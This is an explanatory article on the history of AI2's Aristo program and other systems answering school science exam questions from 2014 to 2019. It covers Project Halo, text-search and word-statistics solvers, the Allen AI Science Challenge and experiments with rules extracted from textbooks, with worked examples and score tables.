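# AI on School Science Exams, 2014 to 2019: From Retrieval and Rules to Language Models

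## What were the exams, and why were machines set to take them?

Aristo is a computer program that answers school science questions. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, built it over about six years and tested it mainly on the Regents exams, New York State's standardized tests. Early versions searched text, counted words and applied rules that other programs had extracted from textbooks. Most of the 2019 version's score came from pretrained language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict words in large amounts of text and then on a particular task.

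Accounts of this period usually cite two results. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reported that the best entry in a public contest answered 59.3% of 2,583 8th-grade questions correctly. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo answered 91.6% of 119 8th-grade Regents questions correctly.

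The project began with an exam for younger pupils, the 4th-grade Regents science exam, which children take at nine or ten. One question is "The movement of soil by wind or water is called", with condensation, evaporation, erosion and friction as the options. Any school glossary defines erosion in much the same words, so a program that can search text has a good chance of answering correctly. Clark (2015), in *Elementary School Science and Math Tests as a Driver for AI*, put this question among the basic ones, which test definitions, categories and plain facts.

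Another item is "Which example describes an organism taking in nutrients?" The choices are a dog burying a bone, a girl eating an apple, an insect crawling on a leaf and a boy planting tomatoes. Few texts state that a girl eating an apple is an organism taking in nutrients, so a program has to combine two facts, that eating involves taking in nutrients and that apples contain them.

An even harder item asks which surface is best for a roller-skate race that fourth graders are planning: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass. Word statistics are misleading here because "sand" often appears near "surface", "grass" near "race", and "gravel" near "graders". (A grader is also a machine that smooths roads.) Clark derives the right answer from four pieces of everyday knowledge: a roller-skate race involves skating, people skate on a surface, skating works best on a smooth surface, and blacktop is smooth.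 Other items require an understanding of experimental method. In one, a student gives two identical plants the same soil and water but puts one by a sunny window and the other in a dark room, and the pupil must name what the experiment tests. The pupil needs some idea of what a controlled experiment is and must also know that a dark room has no light.

### From Digital Aristotle to Aristo

Allen wanted a machine that held scientific knowledge long before AI2 existed. He called it a Digital Aristotle, an "easy-to-use, all-encompassing knowledge storehouse", and his company Vulcan funded Project Halo to work towards it. The project began with a six-month pilot. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) dates the pilot to 2002, while the Aristo team dates it to 2003. Teams from SRI International, Cycorp and Ontoprise each encoded 70 pages of introductory college chemistry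 by hand in a formal language that a program could reason over. Their systems answered between 30% and 50% of the related questions from the Advanced Placement (AP) test, on which American high-school students can earn college credit. The organisers put the cost at about $10,000 a page for each team.

The reasoning worked fairly well for a first attempt, but most of the labour came before it. Specialists in knowledge representation had to encode the textbook and then translate every exam question from English into logic.

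Halo's second phase, from 2004, tried to remove the need for specialists with AURA, a system that let biologists, chemists and physicists enter textbook knowledge themselves by drawing graphs of labelled boxes and arrows. Its designers left out automatic reading because they did not expect any such technique to represent the material precisely enough. Gunning and colleagues tested AURA on questions written by AP teachers, which the people entering the knowledge had not prepared for. The expert-built knowledge base answered 47% of the biology questions and 18% of the chemistry questions. The biology expert had spent about 600 hours on 44 pages, or nearly 14 hours a page. A separate team of three biologists later reached 75% on the same biology questions, so patient encoding by hand could produce good answers.

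AURA still could not process exam questions as written. Users had to rewrite each question in a simplified, controlled English, often over several attempts, split multiple-choice items into one question per option, and describe by hand whatever a diagram showed. Because these users knew the correct answers, Gunning and colleagues called their results an upper bound on what ordinary users would get. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues later wrote that Halo ended because it never scaled up to acquiring textbook knowledge reliably and could not handle questions in full natural language.

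Peter Clark, a co-author of the Halo report, went on to manage Halo's successor at AI2, Aristo, whose name was meant to suggest Aristotle as a child. Papers by project members date its launch to either 2013 or 2014. By October 2013, Clark, Harrison and Balasubramanian (2013) had written in *A study of the knowledge base requirements* that they wanted a computer to pass a fourth-grade science test and expected to acquire much of the necessary knowledge semi-automatically.

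The new project's rules seemed designed to avoid Halo's problems. Aristo would receive questions exactly as the examiners had printed them. It would get most of its knowledge automatically, from text, and machine learning would have a central part. It would also start with elementary science instead of college science. Clark chose to start there because the language of tests for six- to eleven-year-olds looked manageable, while the problems were still very difficult. An expert can copy the laws of chemistry out of a textbook, but elementary science questions also require everyday knowledge that textbooks don't cover, such as which surfaces are good for roller skating.

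### The case for school exams

AI researchers already had a famous test of machine intelligence, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, which counts a machine as intelligent if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Schoenick and colleagues had three objections to using this test as a target. First, it didn't specify the judges, and a computer scientist would ask far more revealing questions than a random member of the public. Second, contestants had fooled judges with programs that only retrieved stock sentences. Third, a pass-or-fail result doesn't measure the progress of a team that is still far from passing. They added that Turing had meant the test as a thought experiment, not as a goal for engineers.

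In *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, Clark and Etzioni (2016) listed what a replacement for the Turing test would need. It should require a machine to answer varied and complex questions, show common sense and knowledge of the world, and acquire new knowledge at scale. It should also give a clear score, include easy and hard questions, resist tricks, and be ambitious but realistic. They argued that school exams do well on nearly all of these criteria. People outside AI write the exams for their own purposes, and researchers can compare a machine's numerical marks with children's.

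Clark and Etzioni thought it riskier for researchers to write their own test. Their example was the Winograd schema, a set of short, uniform puzzles that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. They warned that such a stylised format invites a specialised method that works only on the puzzles, and that researchers who write questions about common sense tend to test their own idea of it. Oren Etzioni, then AI2's chief executive, also made the case for school tests to a wider public. MIT Technology Review (2015) described him trying to persuade other researchers to adopt them, and illustrated Aristo with a question about the season in which a rabbit's fur is thickest. The program had found in a fourth-grade study guide that bears grow thicker pelts in winter, and had combined this with the fact that rabbits are mammals.

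Much of this argument depends on what high marks require. Clark and Etzioni granted that a search engine or simple word statistics could answer some exam questions, and they counted this as an advantage because it let newcomers make a start. But they claimed that such methods would not be enough for high marks, which would require "increasingly sophisticated internal models of the world". This was a conjecture, as they partly acknowledged. Clark wrote in 2015 that some people might think large-corpus statistics and deep learning sufficient even for the complex questions, and invited them to prove it. A year later he and Etzioni wrote that success by data and computing power alone would itself be "a startling result".

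The exam's proponents also did not present it as a complete measure of intelligence. It leaves out dialogue, speech and physical tasks, and they recommended it as one part of a battery of tests. Some critics doubted its value even for that. Davis (2016), in *How to Write Science Questions that Are Easy for People*, objected that exams designed to be hard for people often don't test what is easy for people and hard for computers.

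### What the scores count

Aristo never took a whole exam. AI2 counted only non-diagram, multiple-choice (NDMC) questions, and these make up about 45% of the 4th-grade Regents science exam, 25% of the 8th-grade exam and 40% of the 12th-grade exam. (The last is the Living Environment exam, a high-school biology test that AI2 classed as 12th grade.)

Most of the missing questions were left out because they have diagrams. Clark and Etzioni estimated that between 45% and 65% of Regents science questions, depending on the exam, contain a diagram that the pupil needs, such as a food chain, map, circuit or graph. Questions that require a written answer are also missing, but most of these have diagrams too. Of 482 written-answer questions in thirteen years of 8th-grade exams, only 38 had no diagram. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues said they left out written-answer questions because few remained once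 those with diagrams were removed, and because they often require explanation and synthesis.

The omission limits what "passing" can mean. New York treats 65% on the entire exam as meeting its standards. A program that got every 8th-grade NDMC question right and left the rest blank would have answered about a quarter of the paper. In 2016 Clark and Etzioni wrote that no system came "even close to passing a full 4th grade science exam". Later scores on NDMC questions neither support nor contradict that statement.

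Almost every NDMC question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. A program that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will average 62.5%. By the same arithmetic, the contest winner's 59.3% corresponds to knowing about 46% of the answers, and Aristo's 91.6% to knowing about 89%.

Researchers often use four terms when reporting these scores. A solver is a self-contained method that scores each answer option and picks the highest-scoring one. An ensemble combines several solvers or models by adding up their weighted scores. A corpus is a large body of text that a program searches or takes statistics from; Aristo's largest came from a Web crawl and held about 50 billion words and other tokens. Textual entailment is the relation in which one text implies another, as "table salt is a compound of sodium and chlorine" implies "table salt is a compound".

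A held-out test set consists of questions that the builders keep from the system and from themselves until the final scoring. *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge* (Khashabi, Khot and colleagues, 2016) shows why one is needed. Its solver scored 85.0% on 108 fourth-grade Regents questions that the team had used while building it, but 61.5% on 129 hidden questions from other years of the same exam.

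AI2 used several question sets between 2015 and 2019, all of them non-diagram multiple choice (NDMC). *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the largest, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which was assembled from many states' exams and divided into an Easy and a Challenge part. ARC is unrelated to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the puzzle benchmark now known as ARC-AGI.

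| Question set | Years | Grade | All questions | Held-out test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regents, 2016 version | 2016 | 4 | 237 | 129 |
| Allen AI Science Challenge (the public contest) | 2015–16 | 8 | 5,083 | 2,583 |
| ARC, Easy | 2018–19 | 3–9 | 5,197 | 2,376 |
| ARC, Challenge | 2018–19 | 3–9 | 2,590 | 1,172 |
| Regents, 2019 version | 2019 | 4 | 256 | 109 |
| Regents, 2019 version | 2019 | 8 | 269 | 119 |
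| Regents (Living Environment) | 2019 | 12 | 1,579 | 632 |

The rows overlap because ARC contains all 525 of the 2019 version's 4th- and 8th-grade Regents questions, and 43% of ARC comes from the contest's collection.

Scores in different rows are not directly comparable, even for the same grade. In 2019 Clark, Etzioni and colleagues ran a plain text-search solver, of a type AI2 had used for years, on the three Regents test sets. It scored 64.5% on the 109 4th-grade questions, 66.6% on the 119 8th-grade questions and 41.2% on the 632 12th-grade questions. Its 8th-grade score was higher than the 59.3% that won the 2016 contest, also on 8th-grade questions, although the winner had combined fifteen models. The search solver's very large corpus may account for some of the difference, but the Regents questions were probably also easier for programs. The rise from 59.3% to 91.6% therefore overstates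 the improvement in the software. On the same 119 questions, text search scored 66.6% and the full system scored 91.6%, which is a fairer comparison and still a very large gain.

The number of questions also limits how finely a test can distinguish between programs. One question out of 119 is worth 0.84 percentage points, so Aristo's 91.6% means 109 right answers and ten wrong ones. Khashabi and colleagues calculated that on their 129 questions two solvers had to differ by 9 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Many of the improvements reported on the Regents sets before 2019 were smaller than that. ARC's larger test sets allow finer distinctions. For a program that gets 60% of the 2,376 Easy questions right, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, compared with about 9 points on a set of 119.

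## How far did searching text and counting words get?

Three of Aristo's solvers relied on text alone. The IR solver searched for a sentence that stated the answer, the PMI solver counted how often words from the question appeared near words from each option, and ACME looked for a scientific term that connected the question to an option. IR and PMI each answered about 60% of the questions correctly on a 4th-grade Regents test. The winners of the public 8th-grade contest reached almost the same score with similar methods.

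### Searching for a sentence

Suppose a question reads "Infections may be caused by", and the options are mutations, microorganisms, toxic substances and climate changes. The information retrieval (IR) solver joins the question to the first option and searches a corpus for "Infections may be caused by mutations". The search engine scores sentences by how well they match this query, usually giving more weight to rare words. The option's score is that of the best-scoring sentence that shares at least one word with the question and at least one with the option, ignoring words such as "the" and "of". The solver scores the other three options the same way and picks the one with the highest score.

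The overlap rule matters because a sentence could match the question almost perfectly but mention none of the options. Without the rule, that sentence could rank first for all four options, leaving no basis for choosing between them.

Clark and colleagues' 2019 overview of Aristo uses the infections question as an example of a "lookup" question, whose answer appears somewhere in the corpus. Their corpus contained the sentence "Products contaminated with microorganisms may cause infection", which was enough for the IR solver to answer the question. This method depends heavily on its corpus. The version that Khashabi and colleagues tested in 2016 searched sentences from a very large Web crawl, plus about 80,000 sentences from a Regents study guide, school textbooks and Web pages on similar topics.

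The score measures shared words, so a sentence that contradicts an option can still raise that option's score. If the corpus contained "Mutations do not cause infections", that sentence would count in favour of mutations.

### Counting words that appear together

The PMI solver doesn't need any one sentence to contain the answer. It measures how strongly the words of the question and the words of an option go together across the whole corpus, using pointwise mutual information (PMI). For two words or phrases x and y, the formula is:

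PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Here p(x) is the probability that a short window of text contains x, p(y) is the same for y, and p(x, y) is the probability that one window contains both. If the phrases occurred independently, p(x, y) would equal p(x) times p(y), so the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm, the PMI, would be 0. A positive PMI means the phrases appear together more often than chance predicts, and a negative PMI means they do so less often.

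As an example with invented counts, suppose a corpus has one million windows and the solver is comparing "microorganisms" with "climate" as answers to the infections question. To keep the example short, the solver uses only two words from the question, "infections" and "caused".

| Pair of words (invented counts) | Windows containing each word | Shared windows expected by chance | Actual shared windows | Ratio | PMI (base-10 log) |
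|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infections, microorganisms | 1,000 and 500 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 2.00 |
| caused, microorganisms | 10,000 and 500 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| infections, climate | 1,000 and 20,000 | 20 | 60 | 3 | 0.48 |
| caused, climate | 10,000 and 20,000 | 200 | 400 | 2 | 0.30 |

The average PMI is 1.15 for "microorganisms" and 0.39 for "climate", so the solver picks "microorganisms". In these counts, "climate" shares more windows with "infections" than "microorganisms" does, 60 against 50. But "climate" is forty times as common, so it would appear near "infections" 20 times by chance alone. PMI corrects for this.

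The real solver does the same with many more pairs. It breaks the question and the option into single words, two-word and three-word phrases, and pairs of words with a gap between them, then averages the PMI of every question phrase with every option phrase. Clark and colleagues used a ten-word window and Aristo's largest Web corpus, which was 280 GB. The method needs a corpus of roughly this size because two uncommon words rarely appear within ten words of each other, and a count of one or two is weak evidence that they are related.

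### Linking through a scientific term

ACME, the Abstract-Concrete Mapping Engine, uses a scientific term to connect a question to its answer. Turney (2017) described the method, under the name Multivex, in *Leveraging Term Banks for Answering Complex Questions*. The paper's premise is that every question has a key concept that links it to the best answer, so finding that concept helps a program choose the answer.

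Turney's example is a middle-school question about why earthquakes are more frequent in California than in Massachusetts. The correct answer is that California lies on the boundary of two crustal plates and Massachusetts does not. Other options mention igneous rock, soft rock and a continental plate, which are also geological. To answer correctly, ACME has to associate "earthquakes" more strongly with "boundary" and "crustal plates" than with the terms in the other options.

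To build the system, Turney merged 52 science glossaries, most of them from school websites, into a bank of 9,356 terms. For each term, the program collected up to 50,000 sentences containing it from the same Web crawl that the PMI solver used. It dropped terms with fewer than ten sentences, which left 9,009, while the 2019 version of ACME used about 5,000. The program recorded which words, and which pairs of nearby words, appeared in each term's sentences. A pair got a high weight if it was frequent in the sentences for one term and absent from those for most others. For example, the pair "boundary" and "earthquake" has a high weight under the term "earthquakes".

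For each answer option, ACME compares the question and option with all 9,009 terms and keeps the ten that fit best. It cuts these to four, and then to one, with slower and finer comparisons. One comparison tests whether words appear near the same words as in the term's sentences, since "boundary" has different neighbours in texts about earthquakes and in texts about solids. Another tests whether the question and option together resemble any whole sentence in the term's collection. The option's score is an average of eight such measures, and ACME picks the option with the highest score. A four-option question took about five seconds on a desktop computer.

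Turney tested the system on 2,969 questions from grades 3 to 8. It scored 51.8%, and a plain search with Lucene, a widely used open-source search engine, scored 49.1% on the same corpus. With that many questions, the 2.7-point gap was statistically significant, but it was small for such an elaborate method. Most of the gain seems to have come from matching word pairs. When Turney removed the eight measures one at a time, removing either of the two that matched word pairs lowered the score by about 2 points, while removing either of the two that matched single words made no real difference.

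Both programs scored higher on public questions than on questions that AI2 had licensed from private companies. ACME scored 60.6% on 282 public middle-school questions and 49.0% on 1,631 licensed ones. The contest also used licensed questions, so this fits the earlier evidence that its questions were harder for programs than Regents questions.

Turney also tried replacing ACME's long lists of word and word-pair counts with embeddings, which many researchers preferred at the time. Embeddings are lists of a few hundred numbers that place words with similar uses close together. They lowered ACME's score to between 43.7% and 48.8%, depending on the type of embedding. He thought the score fell because facts are rare and specific, while embeddings capture the general use of a word such as "plates" but lose the unusual combination "crustal plates".

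From this experiment, Turney predicted that question answering would have to move away from embeddings as it shifted from the meanings of words to those of sentences. The language models that later raised Aristo's score instead used dense vectors throughout. But the experiment tested only embeddings that give a word the same vector wherever it appears, while the later models compute a new vector for the word in each sentence. Turney had suggested something close to this as future work, a neural network that would be trained on questions and use attention, a mechanism for giving some words more weight than others.

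### What the solvers scored, and why they stopped there

Khashabi and colleagues tested both solvers on 129 held-out 4th-grade Regents questions. The IR solver scored 58.5% and the PMI solver 60.7%, a difference of 2.2 points, or about three questions. The study needed a difference of 9 points for significance, so neither solver was measurably better.

Both solvers had done better on the 108 questions from other years that the team used during development, where IR scored 70.7% and PMI 73.6%. Neither learns from exam questions as a trained model does, so overfitting (learning the quirks of the development questions) is unlikely to explain all of the drop of 12 or 13 points. The held-out years may have been harder for programs. If so, part of the larger drop that Khashabi and colleagues saw in their own solver probably had the same cause.

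In *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* (2016), Clark, Etzioni and colleagues combined the two solvers with simple inference over a knowledge base. The combined system scored 71.3% on the same six years of exams, more than 10 points above either solver alone, so the methods must have failed on partly different questions.

The roller-skate question, whose right answer is blacktop, shows how these methods fail. The PMI formula gives every word pair equal weight. "Graders" only identifies who is planning the race, but its misleading link with "gravel" counts as much in the average as the link between "roller-skate" and "blacktop". The answer depends on smoothness, which neither the question nor the options mention, so the solver never looks it up. The IR solver would need a sentence about skating on blacktop, in roughly those words. A larger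 corpus might contain one, which is how such methods improve, but examiners can ask about everyday situations that nobody has described in a sentence.

Word statistics can only partly answer another question that Clark and Etzioni discussed. Pupils must choose why a bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one: the smooth road has less gravity, more gravity, less friction or more friction. Texts about smooth and rough surfaces often mention friction and rarely mention gravity, so word statistics should rule out the two gravity options. They are much less help in choosing between the other two. A sentence such as "A rough road has more friction than a smooth one" supports "less friction" as the answer, but it has more words in common with "more friction". A solver that always narrowed four options to two and then guessed would score 50% on average.

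Questions with several true options are a different difficulty. One item notes that apple trees can live for many years while bean plants usually live for a few months, and asks what this suggests. The correct answer is "Different plants have different life spans", but another option, "plants produce many offspring", is true of many plants and unrelated to the statement. A text search can find evidence for both. Khashabi and colleagues found a related weakness, since both solvers lost many points when irrelevant but common words replaced the wrong options.

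Clark predicted in 2015 that retrieval and word-matching methods would "eventually reach a limit". AI2's own solvers had stopped improving at around 60%, but other teams might have done better with the same methods.

### The Allen AI Science Challenge

AI2 tested this in a public contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. The Allen AI Science Challenge ran from 7 October 2015 to 13 February 2016, with prizes of $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000. Entrants had to build a program that answered four-option multiple-choice questions in 8th-grade science. According to Schoenick and colleagues, 780 teams took part and 170 submitted a final model. Teams had to hand over their code so that AI2 could check their scores and whether they had followed the rules.

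Some of the questions needed only a fact, such as the number of chromosomes in a human body cell. Others needed some understanding of how people behave. One asked how city administrators can encourage energy conservation, and the options were lower parking fees, larger parking lots, cheaper gasoline, and cheaper bus and subway fares. Answering it requires knowing that "energy" here means fuel for transport, and that people who can ride a bus cheaply will drive less.

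AI2 had licensed 5,083 questions and gave the teams 2,500 of them for training. The organisers worried that people would answer the remaining questions by hand, so they hid those questions among artificially generated decoys. During the contest, teams tested their programs on a validation set of 8,132 questions, of which only 800 were real. A week before the end, they received the final set of 21,298 questions, of which 2,583 were real. The final set included the validation set, so the teams had already seen 800 of the real questions.

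AI2's baseline, a Lucene search over Wikipedia, scored 40.7% on the final questions. Scores on the contest's leaderboard rose from 32.5% at the start to 58.8% by the end of January, two weeks before the deadline, according to Clark and Etzioni. The top three finished with 59.31%, 58.34% and 58.26%. With 2,583 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 2 points either way, so the order of the three means little.

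### How the winners did it

Chaim Linhart took first place with a combination of 15 gradient-boosting models. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it. Each model took a list of features, or numbers describing one answer option, and estimated whether that option was correct.

Most of the useful features came from searches. Linhart assembled a corpus from study-guide and quiz websites, open-source textbooks and Wikipedia, and searched it in many ways, using different weightings and cutting words down to their stems. Each search produced another score for how well an answer option matched the question. Linhart estimated that the search features alone could reach about 55%.

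The rest of the score came from the form of the questions, including the length of the question and of each option, whether the options were numbers, whether one of them was "none of the above", and how the options related to each other. Examiners have habits in how they write right and wrong answers, and a program with 2,500 examples can learn some of them, much as a pupil can learn to be suspicious of certain kinds of option. By Linhart's figures, these features added 4 or 5 points, but the gain doesn't measure a program's knowledge of science.

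Linhart used 15 small models instead of one large one because there were only 2,500 training questions. With so little data, a large model tends to rely on the strongest features and ignore the others. Each small model saw a different subset of the features, so it had to use some that a large model would have neglected. A weighted average of the 15 models' scores gave the final score for each option.

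Second place went to a team from Talkwalker, a social-media analytics company in Luxembourg, led by Benedikt Wilbertz. Their corpus took up 180 GB once indexed, the largest among the winners. Besides search scores, they used PMI and embeddings. Unlike the other two winners, they also trained a classifier to tell true pairs of terms and definitions from false ones. The true pairs came from a flashcard website, and the team made the false ones by shuffling the definitions. The classifier's output became a feature in a gradient-boosting model that learned to rank the answer options against each other.

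Alejandro Mosquera, from Reading in the UK, came third with a simpler model, logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The features came from searches, embeddings and the form of the question. Mosquera compared the options two at a time. Four options make twelve ordered pairs, and for each pair the program predicted whether the left option was correct, the right one was, or neither was. Comparing two options is easier to learn than judging one on its own.

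All three winners got their gains mainly from searching text, and all used a learning algorithm to combine the results. Linhart and Mosquera both said that careful choice of the corpus had been crucial. The scores are consistent with this. Linhart's search features scored about 55%, compared with 40.7% for AI2's search over Wikipedia. Part of the difference came from better queries and learned weights, but quiz websites and study guides are also worded much more like exam questions than an encyclopedia is.

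MALL Lab's *Allen AI Challenge* describes the tenth-placed entry, from a machine-reading group at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, which measured each of its methods separately on held-out validation questions. Search scored 49.9%, PMI 41.5%, embeddings 38.3% and a textual entailment program 34%. All the methods together reached 52.7%, 2.8 points more than search alone. Search worked best when the group indexed one or two sentences at a time instead of whole documents, because the text that supported an answer was usually very short.

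PMI scored well below search here, although the two had scored about the same on the 4th-grade Regents questions. The different corpora are a likely reason, since the Bangalore group took its counts from textbooks, Wikipedia and similar sources, while AI2 had used 50 billion tokens from the Web.

The group had also tried to go beyond matching words. It built a graph of school science knowledge with millions of nodes and edges and ran several kinds of inference over it, but the final system used none of the more sophisticated ones. It also tried natural logic, which tests whether one sentence follows from another by editing it step by step, but for almost all questions the program could not connect the retrieved facts with the answer. At a public open day, the finished system competed with visitors, most of them school students, and answered 483 questions correctly to the visitors' 512.

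### The questions that all three winners missed

Schoenick and colleagues published two of the questions that all three winning programs got wrong. One asks what earthquakes tell scientists about the history of the planet. The options are that Earth's climate is constantly changing, that the continents are continually moving, that dinosaurs became extinct about 65 million years ago, and that the oceans are much deeper today than millions of years ago. The dinosaur option is a true statement about the planet's history, so a search will find plenty of text to support it. Rejecting it requires recognizing that earthquakes are not evidence of the extinction. Choosing the right answer, that the continents are moving, also requires connecting earthquakes to the movement of plates, and plates to the continents they carry.

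The other question asks for a correct statement about a star's distance from Earth. It has four options: as the distance decreases, the star's size increases; as the distance increases, its size decreases; as the distance decreases, its apparent brightness increases; or as the distance increases, its apparent brightness increases. The first two make the same claim in opposite directions, so a careful test-taker can rule out both without knowing any astronomy. The last two differ only in "decreases" or "increases", and nearly any text about the brightness of stars will contain the other words. The winners thought that scores of 80% or more would take deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge. This question requires knowing that a light looks brighter from nearby, which a child can learn from a car's headlights.

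## Why did rules extracted from textbooks do no better than matching words?

A program that could apply the rule "a light looks brighter from nearby" to stars would not need to find a sentence that answers the star question. AI2 tried to build such a program in 2014 and 2015. It turned textbook sentences into if-then rules automatically, then tried to prove each answer option from the rules. On 68 unseen 4th-grade Regents questions, its best version scored 52.7%, while a baseline that only matched words against the same rules scored 51.5%. On two larger question sets, the baseline scored about 7 points higher.

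### From a sentence to a rule

Clark presented the extraction method in December 2014 at AKBC, a workshop on building knowledge bases automatically. Khot, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Markov Logic Networks for Question Answering*, then tested how well a program could answer questions using the extracted rules. The rules came from about 47,000 sentences in the Regents 4th-grade syllabus, a commercial study guide and documents found by searching the Web for related terms.

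One of the sentences is "Growing thicker fur in winter helps some animals to stay warm". The program splits it into a condition and a result, and gives a letter to every thing and event:

- If *g* is a growing, *a* is some animals, *f* is thicker fur and *w* is the winter, and if *a* is the agent of *g*, *f* is its object and *g* happens in *w*,
- then there is a staying *s* and a state *r*, warm, such that *g* enables *s*, *a* is the agent of *s* and *r* is its object.

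The agent of an event is whoever or whatever does it, and the object is what it acts on. The program takes the words straight from the sentence, so it treats "some animals" and "thicker fur" only as strings of text.

One exam question reads "A fox grows thick fur as the season changes. This helps the fox to", with the options hide from danger, attract a mate, find food and keep warm. The program turns each option into a true-or-false claim with a setup, which it takes as true, and a query, which it has to prove. For the last option, the setup is that a fox grows thick fur, and the query is that this growing enables the fox to keep warm. The program estimates how probable each query is and picks the option with the most probable one.

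Strict logic fails even on this easy question. The rule refers to "some animals" and "thicker fur", while the question refers to "the fox" and "thick fur". Khot and colleagues bridged such differences with textual entailment scores computed from WordNet, a hand-built database of relations between English words. The rule also has winter as a condition, but the question has only a change of season, and in strict logic one unmet condition blocks a rule. Other questions need two rules in a chain, such as "Animals grow thick fur in winter" followed by "Thick fur helps keep warm".

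### Rules with weights

A Markov Logic Network (MLN) is a set of logical rules with weights, read as a probability model. A situation that breaks a rule becomes less probable instead of impossible. The formula is:

P(X = x) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x) )

Here x is an assignment of true or false to every statement in the problem, such as "the fox keeps warm". Rule i has weight wᵢ, and nᵢ(x) is the number of its instances that hold in that assignment. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

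As an invented example, suppose a network's only rule is "if the fox grows thick fur, the fox keeps warm", with a weight of 1.5, and the fox does grow thick fur. If the fox keeps warm, the rule holds and that outcome scores e^1.5, or about 4.5. If it doesn't, the rule fails and the outcome scores e^0, or 1. The probability that the fox keeps warm is 4.5 out of 5.5, or 82%. A weight of 3 would raise it to 95%, and a weight of 0 would leave it at 50%, as if there were no rule. With an infinite weight, the rule would always hold, as in ordinary logic.

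Markov logic networks (MLNs) seemed well suited to rules that were roughly right but sometimes wrong or incomplete. Khot and colleagues tried three ways of using them.

### Two versions that barely beat guessing

The most direct version put the extracted rules into the network almost unchanged. But an MLN solver has to replace the letters in each rule with every possible thing or event. The fur rule has six letters, so with ten candidates for each, there would be a million copies of that rule.

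Khot and colleagues built one network for each option of 108 development questions, 432 in all. The average network began with about 35 rules. For 34 networks, the solver hit a six-minute limit while still writing out copies of the rules, with an average of 1.4 million copies. The team reduced the number of copies by finding statements that the unbreakable rules forced to be true or false, then simplifying everything else accordingly. On one question this cut about 70,000 copies to 951, while a standard method cut them only to 56,000.

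The direct version scored 33.6%, and time-outs explain only part of this low score. The solver finished all four options on 82 of the 108 questions. Even if all the direct version's correct answers had come from those 82, it would have got only about 44% of those questions right.

The prototype version replaced the letters with single typical things, so instead of a rule about any animal, it had one Animal, one Fur and one Grow. The network treated two things as the same if their words were similar, and each condition of a rule could add some support by itself. The copies no longer multiplied, and the solver finished all the options on 107 of the 108 questions, but it still scored only 34.5%.

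This version failed when two sentences expressed the same idea with different grammar. In "things fall due to gravity", the things are the agent of the falling, while in "a student dropped a ball", the ball is the object of the dropping. WordNet could connect "drop" with "fall" and "ball" with "object", but the network could not match an agent link with an object link, so the gravity rule did not apply to the ball. This version also merged things that had to stay separate. In the question about two identical plants, one by a sunny window and one in a dark room, both plants became the same Plant, so the comparison between them was lost.

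### Praline

The third version, Praline (Probabilistic Alignment and Inference), relied mainly on words and used grammar only as extra evidence. It treated the rule and the question as two diagrams of words joined by labelled links, and the network worked out everything jointly.

Praline matches words in the question with words in the rule, such as "fox" with "some animals" and "thick fur" with "thicker fur". A match is more likely if the neighbouring words also match. Links with the same label count for more than links with different labels, but a different label no longer blocks the match. Praline then estimates the probability that the rule's condition holds. "Winter" has no counterpart in the question, which makes the condition less probable but doesn't rule it out. Praline passes this probability to the rule's result, staying warm, and from there to "keep warm" in the query.

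Praline estimates whether each word holds, but no longer has to estimate whether every possible link between two words holds. Its networks averaged 219 copies of rules, compared with 2,308 for the prototype version, and it took 17 seconds per question.

Khot and colleagues also let Praline chain two rules. Praline applied one rule, checked which facts in the question it had not yet used, and chose the next rule based on those facts. This took 38 seconds a question. Taking the two best-matching rules didn't help, because they were often nearly identical.

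| Version | 108 development questions | 68 unseen questions | Seconds per question (development) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 33.6% | 33.8% | 280 |
| Prototype | 34.5% | 31.3% | 188 |
| Praline, one rule | 48.8% | 46.3% | 17 |
| Praline, two chained rules | 50.3% | 52.7% | 38 |

All of these are 4th-grade Regents NDMC questions. On the unseen set, guessing would get 17 right on average. The direct version got about 23 and the prototype version about 21, so neither was clearly better than guessing. Praline's lead over the direct version was statistically significant. The second rule added about four correct answers on the unseen set and fewer than two on the development set, too few to show that chaining helped.

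Praline also had two restrictions that MLNs do not have by default. One stops rules from proving each other in a circle. The rules include "Living things depend on the sun" and "The sun is a source of energy for living things", and without the restriction each could support the other with no outside evidence. The other restriction, "false unless proven", deals with the 50% in the example above. An MLN treats a statement that no rule mentions as equally likely to be true or false, whereas in a science question it is more sensible to assume that a statement is false until something supports it. Khot and colleagues removed the restrictions in turn:

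| Praline on the 68 unseen questions | One rule | Two chained rules |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrictions | 46.3% | 52.7% |
| Circular proofs allowed | 36.0% | 30.9% |
| "False unless proven" removed | 30.9% | 29.4% |
| Neither restriction | 34.2% | 24.3% |

Circular proofs did more harm with two rules than with one, as one would expect, since two rules give more chances for a circle. Without either restriction, Praline with one rule scored about the same as the direct version. Matching words first was therefore not enough to raise the score, and Praline's designers also had to switch off some of the MLN's normal behaviour.

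### The word-matching baseline

The baseline used the same rules and WordNet scores, but ignored how the words in a rule were connected. It compared the words in each true-or-false claim with those in each candidate rule, and used the best match as the option's score.

| Question set | Questions | Praline, two chained rules | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th-grade Regents, development | 108 | 50.3% | 57.4% |
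| 4th-grade Regents, unseen | 68 | 52.7% | 51.5% |
| 4th and 5th grade, development | 170 | 33.2% | 40.3% |
| 4th and 5th grade, unseen | 176 | 36.6% | 43.3% |

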